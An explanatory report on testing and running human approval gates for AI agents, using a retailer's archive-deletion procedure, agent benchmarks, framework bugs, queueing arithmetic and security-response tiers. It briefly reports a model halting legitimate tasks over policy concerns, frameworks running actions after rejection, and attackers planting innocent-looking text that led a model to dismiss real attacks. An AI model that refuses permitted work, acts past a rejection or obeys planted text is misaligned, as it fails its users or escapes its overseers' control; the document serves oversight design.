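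For the retailer, the simulation needs a copy of the shop database filled with invented orders, the two finance reports, and mock versions of the change desk, finance's mailbox and the lawyers' register of legal holds.

### Rules the agent reads and rules that software enforces

The retailer learns little about its gate from a benchmark in which the agent merely reads the rules. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of an agent on JourneyBench, a set of 703 customer-service conversations. One version had the whole procedure in its prompt. In the other, a control program gave the agent one step at a time, with only that step's tools, and chose the next step based on the result.

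With the control program, GPT-4o's score for following the procedure rose from 0.564 to 0.717 out of 1. The score rose from 0.511 to 0.857 when a tool failed and from 0.309 to 0.530 when the customer lacked some information, but it barely differed when nothing went wrong (0.871 and 0.873). The models are old, and the team's employer, Observe.AI, uses the step-by-step design in its product. Still, the result suggests testing a procedure under faults like these, because a test in which everything works may show no benefit from enforcement.

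Gao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds*, added a policy gate for agents in the same ServiceNow environment. The gate is code in the harness, the software that runs a model's tools and keeps its records. The gate checks every proposed action and allows it, blocks it or requires more evidence.

On 20 test tasks, the harness raised the share of runs without a policy breach for all four models, for example from 55% to 95% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Task completion fell for three of the four. GPT-5.6-Terra's completion rate fell from 55% to 35%, partly because it often stopped after a policy concern instead of looking for a permitted way to finish. The test set is small, so one task changes a rate by five percentage points.

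The harness did not prevent every breach, because the code can check only the facts it receives. If a hidden workflow has changed a record, the gate may allow an action based on the old value. Gao and colleagues therefore had the system infer hidden rules from past runs and test them. With those rules, the models completed 65% to 80% of tasks without a breach, compared with 25% to 50% with the harness alone. When the team removed the code gate from this version for one model, only one more task in 20 involved a breach.

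| Benchmark | Permissions and procedures | Approvals | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntCollabBench, by Yu and colleagues | Enforced by access tokens for each system | Agents give decisions, but no action waits for them | The best model completed 62% of all tasks. On approval cases with several stages, the best result was 40% |
| World of Workflows, by Gupta and colleagues | Described to the agent and scored afterwards | No separate approver | Models completed 2% to 8% of tasks within the rules, or 14% to 30% when they could also see a log of database changes |
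| JourneyBench, by Balaji and colleagues | Described in one version, enforced in the other | No separate approver | Enforcement raised GPT-4o's score from 0.564 to 0.717 |
| MANTRA, by Anand and colleagues | Described to the agent and checked afterwards | Described where the manual requires them | No model complied very well. Missing tool calls caused 76% of failed checks |
| ServiceNow harness, by Gao and colleagues | Enforced by code before each action | Code can demand an approval, but no person gives one | Fewer breaches on all four models, lower completion on three |

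The World of Workflows scores come from late-2025 models. Newer models may score higher, but even a high score would not show that the retailer's approval gate works, because no action in these benchmarks waits for a person's decision.

### Does approved work finish and rejected work stop?

In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, a preprint from November 2026, Deng, Lu and colleagues tested these controls in a simulated company. They measured approvals and rejections separately, because an agent that never does anything would pass every test of rejection. A simple program that refused everything prevented all 100 rejected actions and completed none of the 100 approved ones.

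For the first experiment, the team prepared 100 situations in an online shop, such as cancelling an order or changing an address, and stopped each one at the point where a person approves or rejects the action. They ran every situation twice from the same data, once with each decision, on GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. They then checked the shop's database to see what had happened.

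None of the 300 rejected actions took effect. The models left 7 of the 300 approved requests unfinished, four by GPT-6.1-Sol and three by Claude Haiku 5.5. In five of these cases, the model asked again instead of finishing. One of those questions was reasonable because the model had found a price difference to disclose. In the other two cases, GPT-6.1-Sol confused the address in a customer's profile with the address on an order, and Claude Haiku 5.5 lost track of an approved exchange when the work resumed later in the conversation.

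The models left 68 of a further 3,300 approved runs (2.1%) unfinished. Repeating the exact approved actions in the prompt raised GPT-6.1-Sol's result from 142 to 150 out of 150, but the improvement came from only three tasks and was not statistically significant.

Agent frameworks, the programs that pause an agent for approval and then resume it, caused larger failures. The team replayed the same requests through several of them so the model's choices could not affect the result. CrewAI dropped 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause, although it correctly stopped all 672 rejected ones. The failures occurred where a workflow waits for several parallel branches or chooses between them. After the pause, CrewAI still had the approval and the results of the finished branch but had lost the record that the approved branch was waiting to run. When the team repaired this record-keeping in a copy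 of CrewAI, all 672 approved actions finished.

At the retailer, the log would show an approved move of the archive while the disk kept filling. An engineer might then run the command by hand, bypassing the gate.

Google's Agent Development Kit lost approvals in a different way. When an agent requested two cancellations and the person's two approvals came back in one reply, only one cancellation ran. This happened in all three tasks with each of the three models. Both cancellations ran when the approvals arrived one after the other or in separate replies.

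Another framework, Agno, carried out actions it should have stopped. In one test, a person approved a bank transfer on the condition that enough money stayed in reserve. Another payment then used up the reserve, but Agno made the transfer anyway. In a second test, the person withdrew the approval in a new message, but Agno made the transfer before it processed the message. Each failure occurred in all four approved cases with each model. This is another reason to send finance's objections straight to the gate rather than through the agent's conversation.

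The last experiment used public workflows from n8n, a platform for automating work by connecting services in a diagram. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 such workflows and found that human approval steps were relatively uncommon. Deng and colleagues picked 100 workflows with approval paths they could interpret. Of the 59 that allowed a fair comparison between approval and rejection, four acted after a rejection.

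Three of the four workflows waited for an answer but never checked whether it was yes or no. They sent a reply to a customer, queued a video for production and published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly, but that branch set the status to "Approved". Changing "Approved" to "Pending" fixed it. All four passed a check that only looked for an approval step in the workflow file, so an auditor who sees an approval step in a diagram should also ask for a test in which somebody clicks "Reject".

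These percentages do not estimate how often approvals fail in real companies, because the team deliberately chose risky situations and the CrewAI runs reused only 42 proposals under different conditions. The causes of the failures are more useful than the rates, because the retailer can test for each one.

### A test plan for the archive

The retailer can test the first stage of its procedure, in which the executor takes `orders_archive` out of use. The simulated disk is 95% full, and the testers can move the clock forward. Except where the table shows a different time, notice is at 9:00 on Monday, approval at 15:00, and expiry at 18:00 on Tuesday, as before.

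| Test | What the testers do | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The board approves and finance agrees | The archive moves once, at 9:00 on Tuesday or soon after, with all 2,000,000 rows. No other table changes |
| Reject | The board rejects the request at 15:00 | The archive stays in place, and the log names the person who entered the rejection |
| No answer from the board | Nobody answers before the deadline | The gate refuses the request and logs a timeout, not a person's decision |
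| No answer from finance | The board approves and finance stays silent | The archive moves on Tuesday. After seven days it still exists, and the question goes to the finance director |
| Late approval | The board approves after the deadline | Nothing runs, and the agent has to submit a new request |
| Late objection | Finance objects on Thursday | An engineer gets the reports working again, and the gate blocks permanent deletion |
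| Changed state | After the approval, a tester frees space until the disk is 80% full | The executor refuses, because the reason for the move has gone |
| Owner objects | Finance objects at 16:00 on Monday | The gate cancels the request despite the board's approval. It also refuses a later `DELETE` on the table |
| Log unavailable | A tester makes the log unwritable just before 9:00 on Tuesday | No command runs, and the gate alerts somebody |

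These results follow from the retailer's rules. A company with different rules, such as one that requires the owner's consent for every change, would expect different results.

The testers should repeat the "changed state" test for each fact the approval depends on, such as a new legal hold or a new report that uses the table. They should also repeat the "log unavailable" test with a crash after the archive has moved but before the executor logs the result. The expected outcome is then "unknown", with no second attempt.

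The failures Deng and colleagues found suggest three more tests. Testers can restart the gate after the approval but before the move, approve two requests in a single reply, or approve one of two requests and reject the other.

After every run, the checker should compare the database with a copy from before the run and read the log for the order of events. For the "approve" test, its rules could be:

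```
the archive moved exactly once
the move came after the board's approval
the move came at least 24 hours after finance received the notice
"about to run" was in the log before the move
nothing else in the database changed
```

A script can send most of these requests directly to the gate, which is quick and repeatable. The retailer also needs some runs with the real agent, because a script cannot show whether the model continues correctly after an approval or tries another command after a refusal.

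### How many clean trials are enough?

Suppose the gate wrongly lets through a share `p` of rejected actions. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in `n` trials is:

`(1 − p)^n`

If the true failure rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 299 trials is 0.99^299, or about 5%, and it is lower for higher rates. Statisticians therefore call 1% the upper limit at 95% confidence after 299 trials without a failure. Dividing 3 by the limit gives the approximate number of failure-free trials needed, which is 300 for a limit of 1%.

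| Upper limit on the failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one trial fails, the retailer needs 473 trials with no second failure to support the same 1% limit. If it repairs the fault instead, it should restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different gate.

Deng and colleagues saw no rejected action take effect in 100 trials per model, and they give an upper limit of 3.7% for each model's failure rate. Their method is more cautious than the formula above, which gives 3.0%. Pooling the three models would give 300 trials without a failure, but this would not establish a 1% limit for any one model, and all three faced the same 100 situations.

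Repeating one test 300 times would be even less useful, because the gate will probably return the same result each time. Kaya and colleagues found that repeated runs with live agents also tend to end the same way. The retailer should vary the table, command, timing and wording between trials, while keeping each trial similar to the requests it expects. It also needs separate counts for rejected actions that run and approved actions that don't, because the two failures have different causes.

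A 1% limit may still be too high for permanent deletions. If the board rejected 100 requests a year, about one would still run at a 1% failure rate. Getting the limit down to 0.1% takes nearly 3,000 varied trials, which is practical with a script but expensive with people.

### What a simulation leaves out

The test plan's largest omission is real reviewers who have other work to do. In the tests by Deng and colleagues, the approval decision was built into the test, and in EntCollabBench agents play the approvers. A real head of finance may get the notice at the end of the quarter, skim it between meetings, and answer the wrong request. A colleague from operations may also call to ask for a quick approval. The test plan can show that the gate enforces a decision, but not that the decision will be right or arrive in time.

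Having a language model play a tired manager would not solve this. In JourneyBench, GPT-4o played the customer and sometimes invented information or ended the conversation too early. A model would be no more reliable as a manager, and nobody could tell how closely its mistakes resembled a person's.

The retailer could instead run drills with the real change board. It would mix a few harmful requests, all aimed at a decoy table, into the board's normal work and have the executor refuse them even if the board approves them. The board should know that drills happen but not when. The retailer would learn how long the board takes to answer and how many harmful requests it approves. The drills should be rare, so that reviewers are no more alert than usual.

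Simulations also leave out parts of the company that nobody has written down. A copy of the database does not include the spreadsheet on a finance employee's laptop that reads the archive once a month. Mock tools can hide side effects too. JourneyBench uses prepared replies, so its tool calls change nothing outside the conversation. Even World of Workflows, which runs on real business software, covers only some of the workflows in one system. The retailer could find some of the undocumented uses of the archive by recording which accounts read it over a full quarter before building the simulation.

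Test results also go out of date. The CrewAI failure occurred in version 1.15.37, and another version may behave differently. The retailer should repeat the plan whenever it changes the model, the framework, the gate or its policies.

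## What approval does to speed and error

An approval gate can pass every test in a simulated company and still fail in use, because people who find it too slow will look for ways around it. The retailer needs to know how long each check takes, how many requests its reviewers can handle, and how many mistakes the reviewers will catch or cause.

### Five kinds of delay

Approval involves several delays, and the longest is more than ten million times the shortest.

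| Delay | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check by a program | 24 milliseconds (median) | Measurement by Hossain and colleagues |
| Review by a second model | 3.2 seconds (median) | Measurement by Wu and colleagues |
| One person's decision | 16 to 39 seconds (medians for four interfaces) | Measurement by Hossain and colleagues |
| Queue for that person | 16 to 56 minutes on average | Calculation below |
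| Wait for a weekly board meeting | 3.5 days on average | Calculation, for requests that arrive at random times |

The 24 milliseconds are for a program that traces where files came from. Simpler checks are faster, taking from microseconds to a few milliseconds according to *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a working paper on enforcing rules while an agent runs.

The timing for the model comes from CAPER, which tries out each command before judging it. The trial adds about 0.5 seconds to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, but the evidence speeds up the hardest decisions. With that evidence, 95% of decisions took at most 6.4 seconds, compared with 11.4 seconds for the same model without it. Besanson objects to using a second language model as a check because it can double the time per step and is as unpredictable as the agent it checks. A few extra seconds hardly matter for a deletion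 that waits a day for the data owner, but the unpredictability is another reason not to let the model approve a held action.

Delays add up only if the steps happen one after the other. For the archive, the gate notified finance and sent the change board an approval request at the same time, 9:00 on Monday. The board took six hours, but this added no delay because finance had until 9:00 on Tuesday to object. If the gate had notified finance only after the board approved, the archive would have moved at 15:00 on Tuesday instead of 9:00.

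### How a queue forms

Suppose one reviewer handles 15 requests an hour, or one every four minutes on average. The average time from a request's arrival to its decision, in hours, is:

`1 / (15 − arrivals per hour)`

| Arrivals per hour | Reviewer busy | Wait before the review starts | Average time to a decision | One request in 20 takes longer than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40% | 3 min | 7 min | 20 min |
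| 10 | 67% | 8 min | 12 min | 36 min |
| 12 | 80% | 16 min | 20 min | 1 hour |
| 14 | 93% | 56 min | 60 min | 3 hours |
| 15 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When requests rise from 12 to 14 an hour, the time to a decision triples. At 12 an hour, the reviewer is busy 80% of the time and can catch up after a burst of requests. At 14, the reviewer is busy 93% of the time, so each burst delays later requests for hours.

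The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times follow an exponential distribution, in which most reviews are short and a few are very long. It also assumes that one reviewer takes the requests in order, without breaks, and that nobody withdraws a request. Besanson uses the same kind of model with several reviewers.

Waits in real queues will differ from these figures. If every review took exactly four minutes, the average at 12 arrivals an hour would fall from 20 minutes to 12. The figures are also long-run averages, so waits would be shorter for a while if the reviewer started the day with an empty queue. But agents work at night, and if they send 12 requests an hour for the 16 hours when nobody is at work, the reviewer arrives to find 192 requests, almost 13 hours of work. One fault can also set off many requests at once, which makes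 waits longer than the formula predicts.

More careful reviews can delay decisions by much more than the extra time spent on each request. If 12 requests arrive an hour, spending 4.5 minutes on each instead of 4 raises the average time to a decision from 20 minutes to 45. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this effect in its model of a person who checks drafts written by AI. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so the reviewer checks a draft only if its apparent risk exceeds a threshold that depends on how much the delay matters. Real reviewers may respond to a long queue by reading less, so that the queue looks normal while mistakes increase.

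For that reason, the retailer should not judge its reviewers by waiting time alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load is too high, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. At 14 requests an hour, a second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the average wait for approval from 60 minutes to about 5.

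Long waits also create more work, because an approval may be outdated by the time the action runs. If 10% of approvals needed a new review, 12 requests an hour would require 13.3 reviews, and the average time per review would rise from 20 minutes to 36.

A deadline limits the wait for approval, but when the queue is slow it can cause many requests to be refused. In Besanson's example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more is refused if no manager answers within ten minutes. With one reviewer and 12 requests an hour, about 61% of requests would take longer than that if they all stayed in the queue. Removing expired requests would shorten the queue, but many orders would still be refused without anyone having looked at them. Besanson suggests adding reviewers, changing which requests need a person's approval, or banning the action outright.

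### What reviewers catch and what they refuse

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a company needs to convert error percentages into expected numbers of cases before they can define an operating policy. Suppose the retailer's agents make 1,000 proposals, of which 40 are harmful, though nobody knows the true share. The table applies the error rates and median decision times of the 80 volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study.

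| Interface | Harmful actions that run | Legitimate actions refused | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 22 | 80 | 4.5 hours |
| Exact action | 17 | 96 | 6.5 hours |
| Plain log | 13 | 120 | 10.7 hours |
| Consequence summary | 10 | 136 | 9.2 hours |

Compared with the conventional prompt, the fullest interface stops about 12 more harmful actions, but it also leads to 56 more wrong refusals and roughly doubles reading time. Stopping each additional harmful action therefore takes about 23 extra minutes of reading and leads to four or five more wrong refusals. That is worthwhile if the harm is the permanent loss of 2 million orders, but not if the action clears test data that the company can load again in an afternoon.

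With either interface, only about 18% of refused actions are harmful, so teams will usually be right to complain about a refusal. They may conclude that the gate is useless even though it stops serious mistakes. Each refusal therefore needs to come with a reason and a quick way to submit a corrected request.

The reading times are probably too low. Each is a median multiplied by 1,000, which leaves out the extra time a few long decisions would add. The volunteers also had everything on one screen and didn't have to phone the finance department. If each review took four minutes, 1,000 reviews would take 67 hours.

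The error rates may not hold outside the study either, because half of its proposals were harmful. Even if they did, reviewers would make more wrong refusals for each extra harmful proposal they stopped as harm became rarer. If 4 in 1,000 proposals were harmful, reviewers using the fullest interface would stop about one more of them than reviewers using the conventional prompt, but would make 58 more wrong refusals.

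The rates would probably change too. A reviewer who finds a problem in every second request stays suspicious, while one who has approved 200 legitimate requests in a row expects the next to be legitimate, and is usually right. The second reviewer would refuse less legitimate work but approve more of the harmful requests. Hossain and colleagues expect this kind of habit to be the main risk when violations are rare, and call for studies that vary the share of harmful requests.

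In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers blocked only 13.6% of harmful requests. If the retailer's reviewers did as badly, about 35 of the 40 harmful actions would run. A change board should do better, and the retailer could use its drills to measure the difference.

### Change boards in human teams

Researchers have studied the slowest form of approval, the board meeting, for years, but only in human teams. DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research group that became part of Google in 2018, surveys people who build and run software about their methods and results. *Accelerate* (2018), by Forsgren, Humble and Kim, draws on about 23,000 survey responses. Teams that needed approval from a manager or board outside the team released changes less often, took longer to deliver them, and took longer to recover from failures. Outside approval had no correlation with the share of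 changes that failed. Teams that relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process, performed better.

DORA's 2019 report found that organizations with formal outside approval were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers, and it again found no evidence that formal approval reduced failures. The 2023 report linked faster code reviews to about 50% better delivery performance. The 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% drop in release stability, which suggests that ordinary review may not keep up when AI helps people produce more changes.

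These results come from surveys, which limits what they can prove. Respondents chose to take part, so people who already favor fast releases may be overrepresented. The same person usually described both the approval process and the team's results, and someone who dislikes the process may rate the results lower. It is also unclear what causes what, since a company may set up a board because its systems are fragile and have failed before, or because a regulator expects one.

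DORA's measure of failure also leaves out the kind of mistake the retailer fears most. It counts a change as failed if the change disrupts the service or needs a repair. Deleting `orders_archive` would not disrupt the service, because the shop never reads that table, so the deletion would count as a success until somebody in finance noticed the data was gone.

*Accelerate* found no clear link between performance and approval that applied only to high-risk changes, such as database changes. The retailer's plan is similar, since it sends only a few actions to the board and lets colleagues or software check the rest. The DORA findings are therefore a strong argument against sending every action to the board, but a weak one against sending it permanent deletions.

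### When waiting causes the damage

The archive can wait a week, but the response to an attack on the company's systems often can't. Security teams contain an attack by disconnecting a computer or disabling an account. *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis* (2026) notes that ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment, may finish in under five minutes. Approval to disconnect the infected computer would come too late after a 20-minute queue. The preprint also says that human decisions and approvals typically take up most of the response time, but gives no measurements.

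Good measurements of approval time are hard to find. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) reports a median of 6.3 seconds for a complete cycle that includes human approval, but its breakdown of 100 trial runs contains no human step. The breakdown lists 2.3 seconds to raise the alert, 3.8 seconds for a language model to write an explanation, and about a quarter of a second for everything else. Timing ends when the recommendation appears on the analyst's screen. If the request then waited 16 minutes in a queue, the software would account for less than 1% of the total time.

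*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared responses with and without human review in a simulation modelled on Google's published infrastructure. The median time to contain an attack was 28.7 minutes with review and 8.9 minutes without it. The 20-minute difference largely reflects Canale's assumption about how long people take. The error figures are more informative. Without review, the system took about 16 automatic actions a day, 2 of them wrongful.

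*OpenSec* (2026) found a higher error rate in simulated incidents, where models took 0.42 to 0.44 wrongful containment actions for every correct one. GPT-5.2 acted after investigating only 27% of an incident. Claude Sonnet 4.5 investigated 70% before acting and had the lowest false-positive rate, though that was still 45%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may be more careful. But the comparison shows that an agent can lose accuracy by acting early, even when no person is involved.

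Nobody seems to have tested in a working company whether requiring approval prevents more damage than the delay causes. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 AI systems for running online services. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within strict limits. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in production, which a company would need to answer the question.

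### Sorting security actions by risk

Many security designs therefore require approval only for some actions. Vallabhaneni and colleagues use three tiers. The agent can collect information freely. It can take reversible steps, such as quarantining a mailbox, after a second model has checked its evidence. A person must approve anything irreversible or especially disruptive, such as disconnecting part of the network. The agent must also prepare a script to reverse each action it proposes. Elsewhere, they say every configuration change needs a person's approval, so it is unclear how much the agent can do in the middle tier. Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, also report that irreversible actions need explicit authorization, but they do not give response times with or without it.

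Sorting can greatly reduce the human workload. In one of Canale's simulations, a day produced 422,509 recorded events. Simple detectors and a program that combined related warnings reduced these to 85 alerts for a language model, plus 21 rare and severe ones that went straight to analysts. The analysts saw 42 to 47 alerts a day, of which two or three were false. The language model took 0.9 or 6.1 seconds per decision, depending on which model was used.

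The risk came from the language model, which removed 90% of the false alerts but also 31% to 44% of the real attacks when it could dismiss alerts freely. Attackers made this worse by writing innocent explanations into fields that the model read. Canale then added fixed rules that sent the riskiest alerts to people whatever the model concluded. Under these rules, the model dismissed none of the 25 attack cases it decided in three simulated companies, but it dismissed four attacks in three new ones. The whole system detected only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had kept out of the tuning. Rules that sort actions well today may therefore fail on new kinds of request, which supports the retailer's decision to send unlisted actions to a person.

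Failing closed, which means refusing an action when nobody answers in time, is right for a deletion but can be a problem in security work, where refusing to disconnect an infected laptop lets the attack continue. The company can avoid this by deciding in advance that an agent may disconnect a single laptop and notify its user, since reconnecting it is easy. That permission should not cover the main database server, because disconnecting it would take the shop offline.

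### Standard changes for agents

Deciding in advance is what IT departments do with a standard change. For an agent, the approved procedure needs limits that the gate can check each time:

```
STANDARD CHANGE 7: add disk space from the reserve
Allowed when:     disk on shop_prod is more than 85% full
Limit:            100 GB at a time, at most twice a week
Not allowed if:   less than 200 GB would remain in the reserve
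Afterwards:       notify operations and finance
Approve again:    after 50 uses, any failure or a new model version
```

If half of the 14 requests an hour are routine and the retailer turns them into standard changes, the average time to a decision for the rest falls from 60 minutes to 7.5. If the routine requests were harmless, a larger share of the requests the reviewer sees will be harmful, which may help the reviewer stay alert.

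*Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) separates the cost of reviewing a task from the cost of keeping it waiting, which rises with the length of the queue. This suggests that reviewers could use quiet periods to check a sample of the standard changes. Held actions should always be reviewed before they run, even in busy periods.

Approving a badly written procedure can cause more mistakes than wrongly approving a single command, because an agent can repeat the procedure every night. The weekly limit in the example restricts the damage, and the new approval after 50 uses gives someone a chance to notice the problem. No study in this area reports how often pre-approved procedures go wrong when an agent carries them out, so the retailer should record the result of each use and compare it with the result it expected.

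### Emergency changes

An emergency change is justified when the harm will occur before anyone can approve the change through the normal route. If the disk will fill in six hours, a reviewer with a 20-minute queue can still decide in time, but a weekly board can't. If it will fill in 15 minutes, the retailer needs either a standard change or a manager on call. The gate can estimate the time left from the disk metrics and show it beside the request, so that the manager doesn't have to rely on the agent's claim that the change is urgent.

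*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that every emergency bypass have a named owner, a reason and a defined scope, along with a record of the evidence available at the time and of what must happen afterwards. For an emergency move of the archive on a Saturday night, the record could look like this:

```
Owner:       On-call manager (staff 0233)
Reason:      Disk 99% full, about 15 minutes left, reserve empty
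Scope:       Move orders_archive to holding_disk. No deletion.
Evidence:    Disk graph and approval screen, saved at 22:40
Afterwards:  Notify finance now. Change board reviews on Monday.
             Buy more storage by Wednesday.
```

The scope line matters most for preventing harm. The manager is deciding quickly with little information, so the approval should cover only an action that someone can reverse on Monday.

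Error rates for emergency changes by agents are also unknown. The retailer can count the emergencies it declares, those the board later considers unnecessary, and the changes it has to reverse. A growing number of unnecessary emergencies would mean that people are using the route to avoid the queue. A high failure rate is harder to interpret, because emergency changes happen when something is already going wrong and might fail more often even with careful approval. There will also be few emergency changes, and twenty without a failure would be enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 14%.
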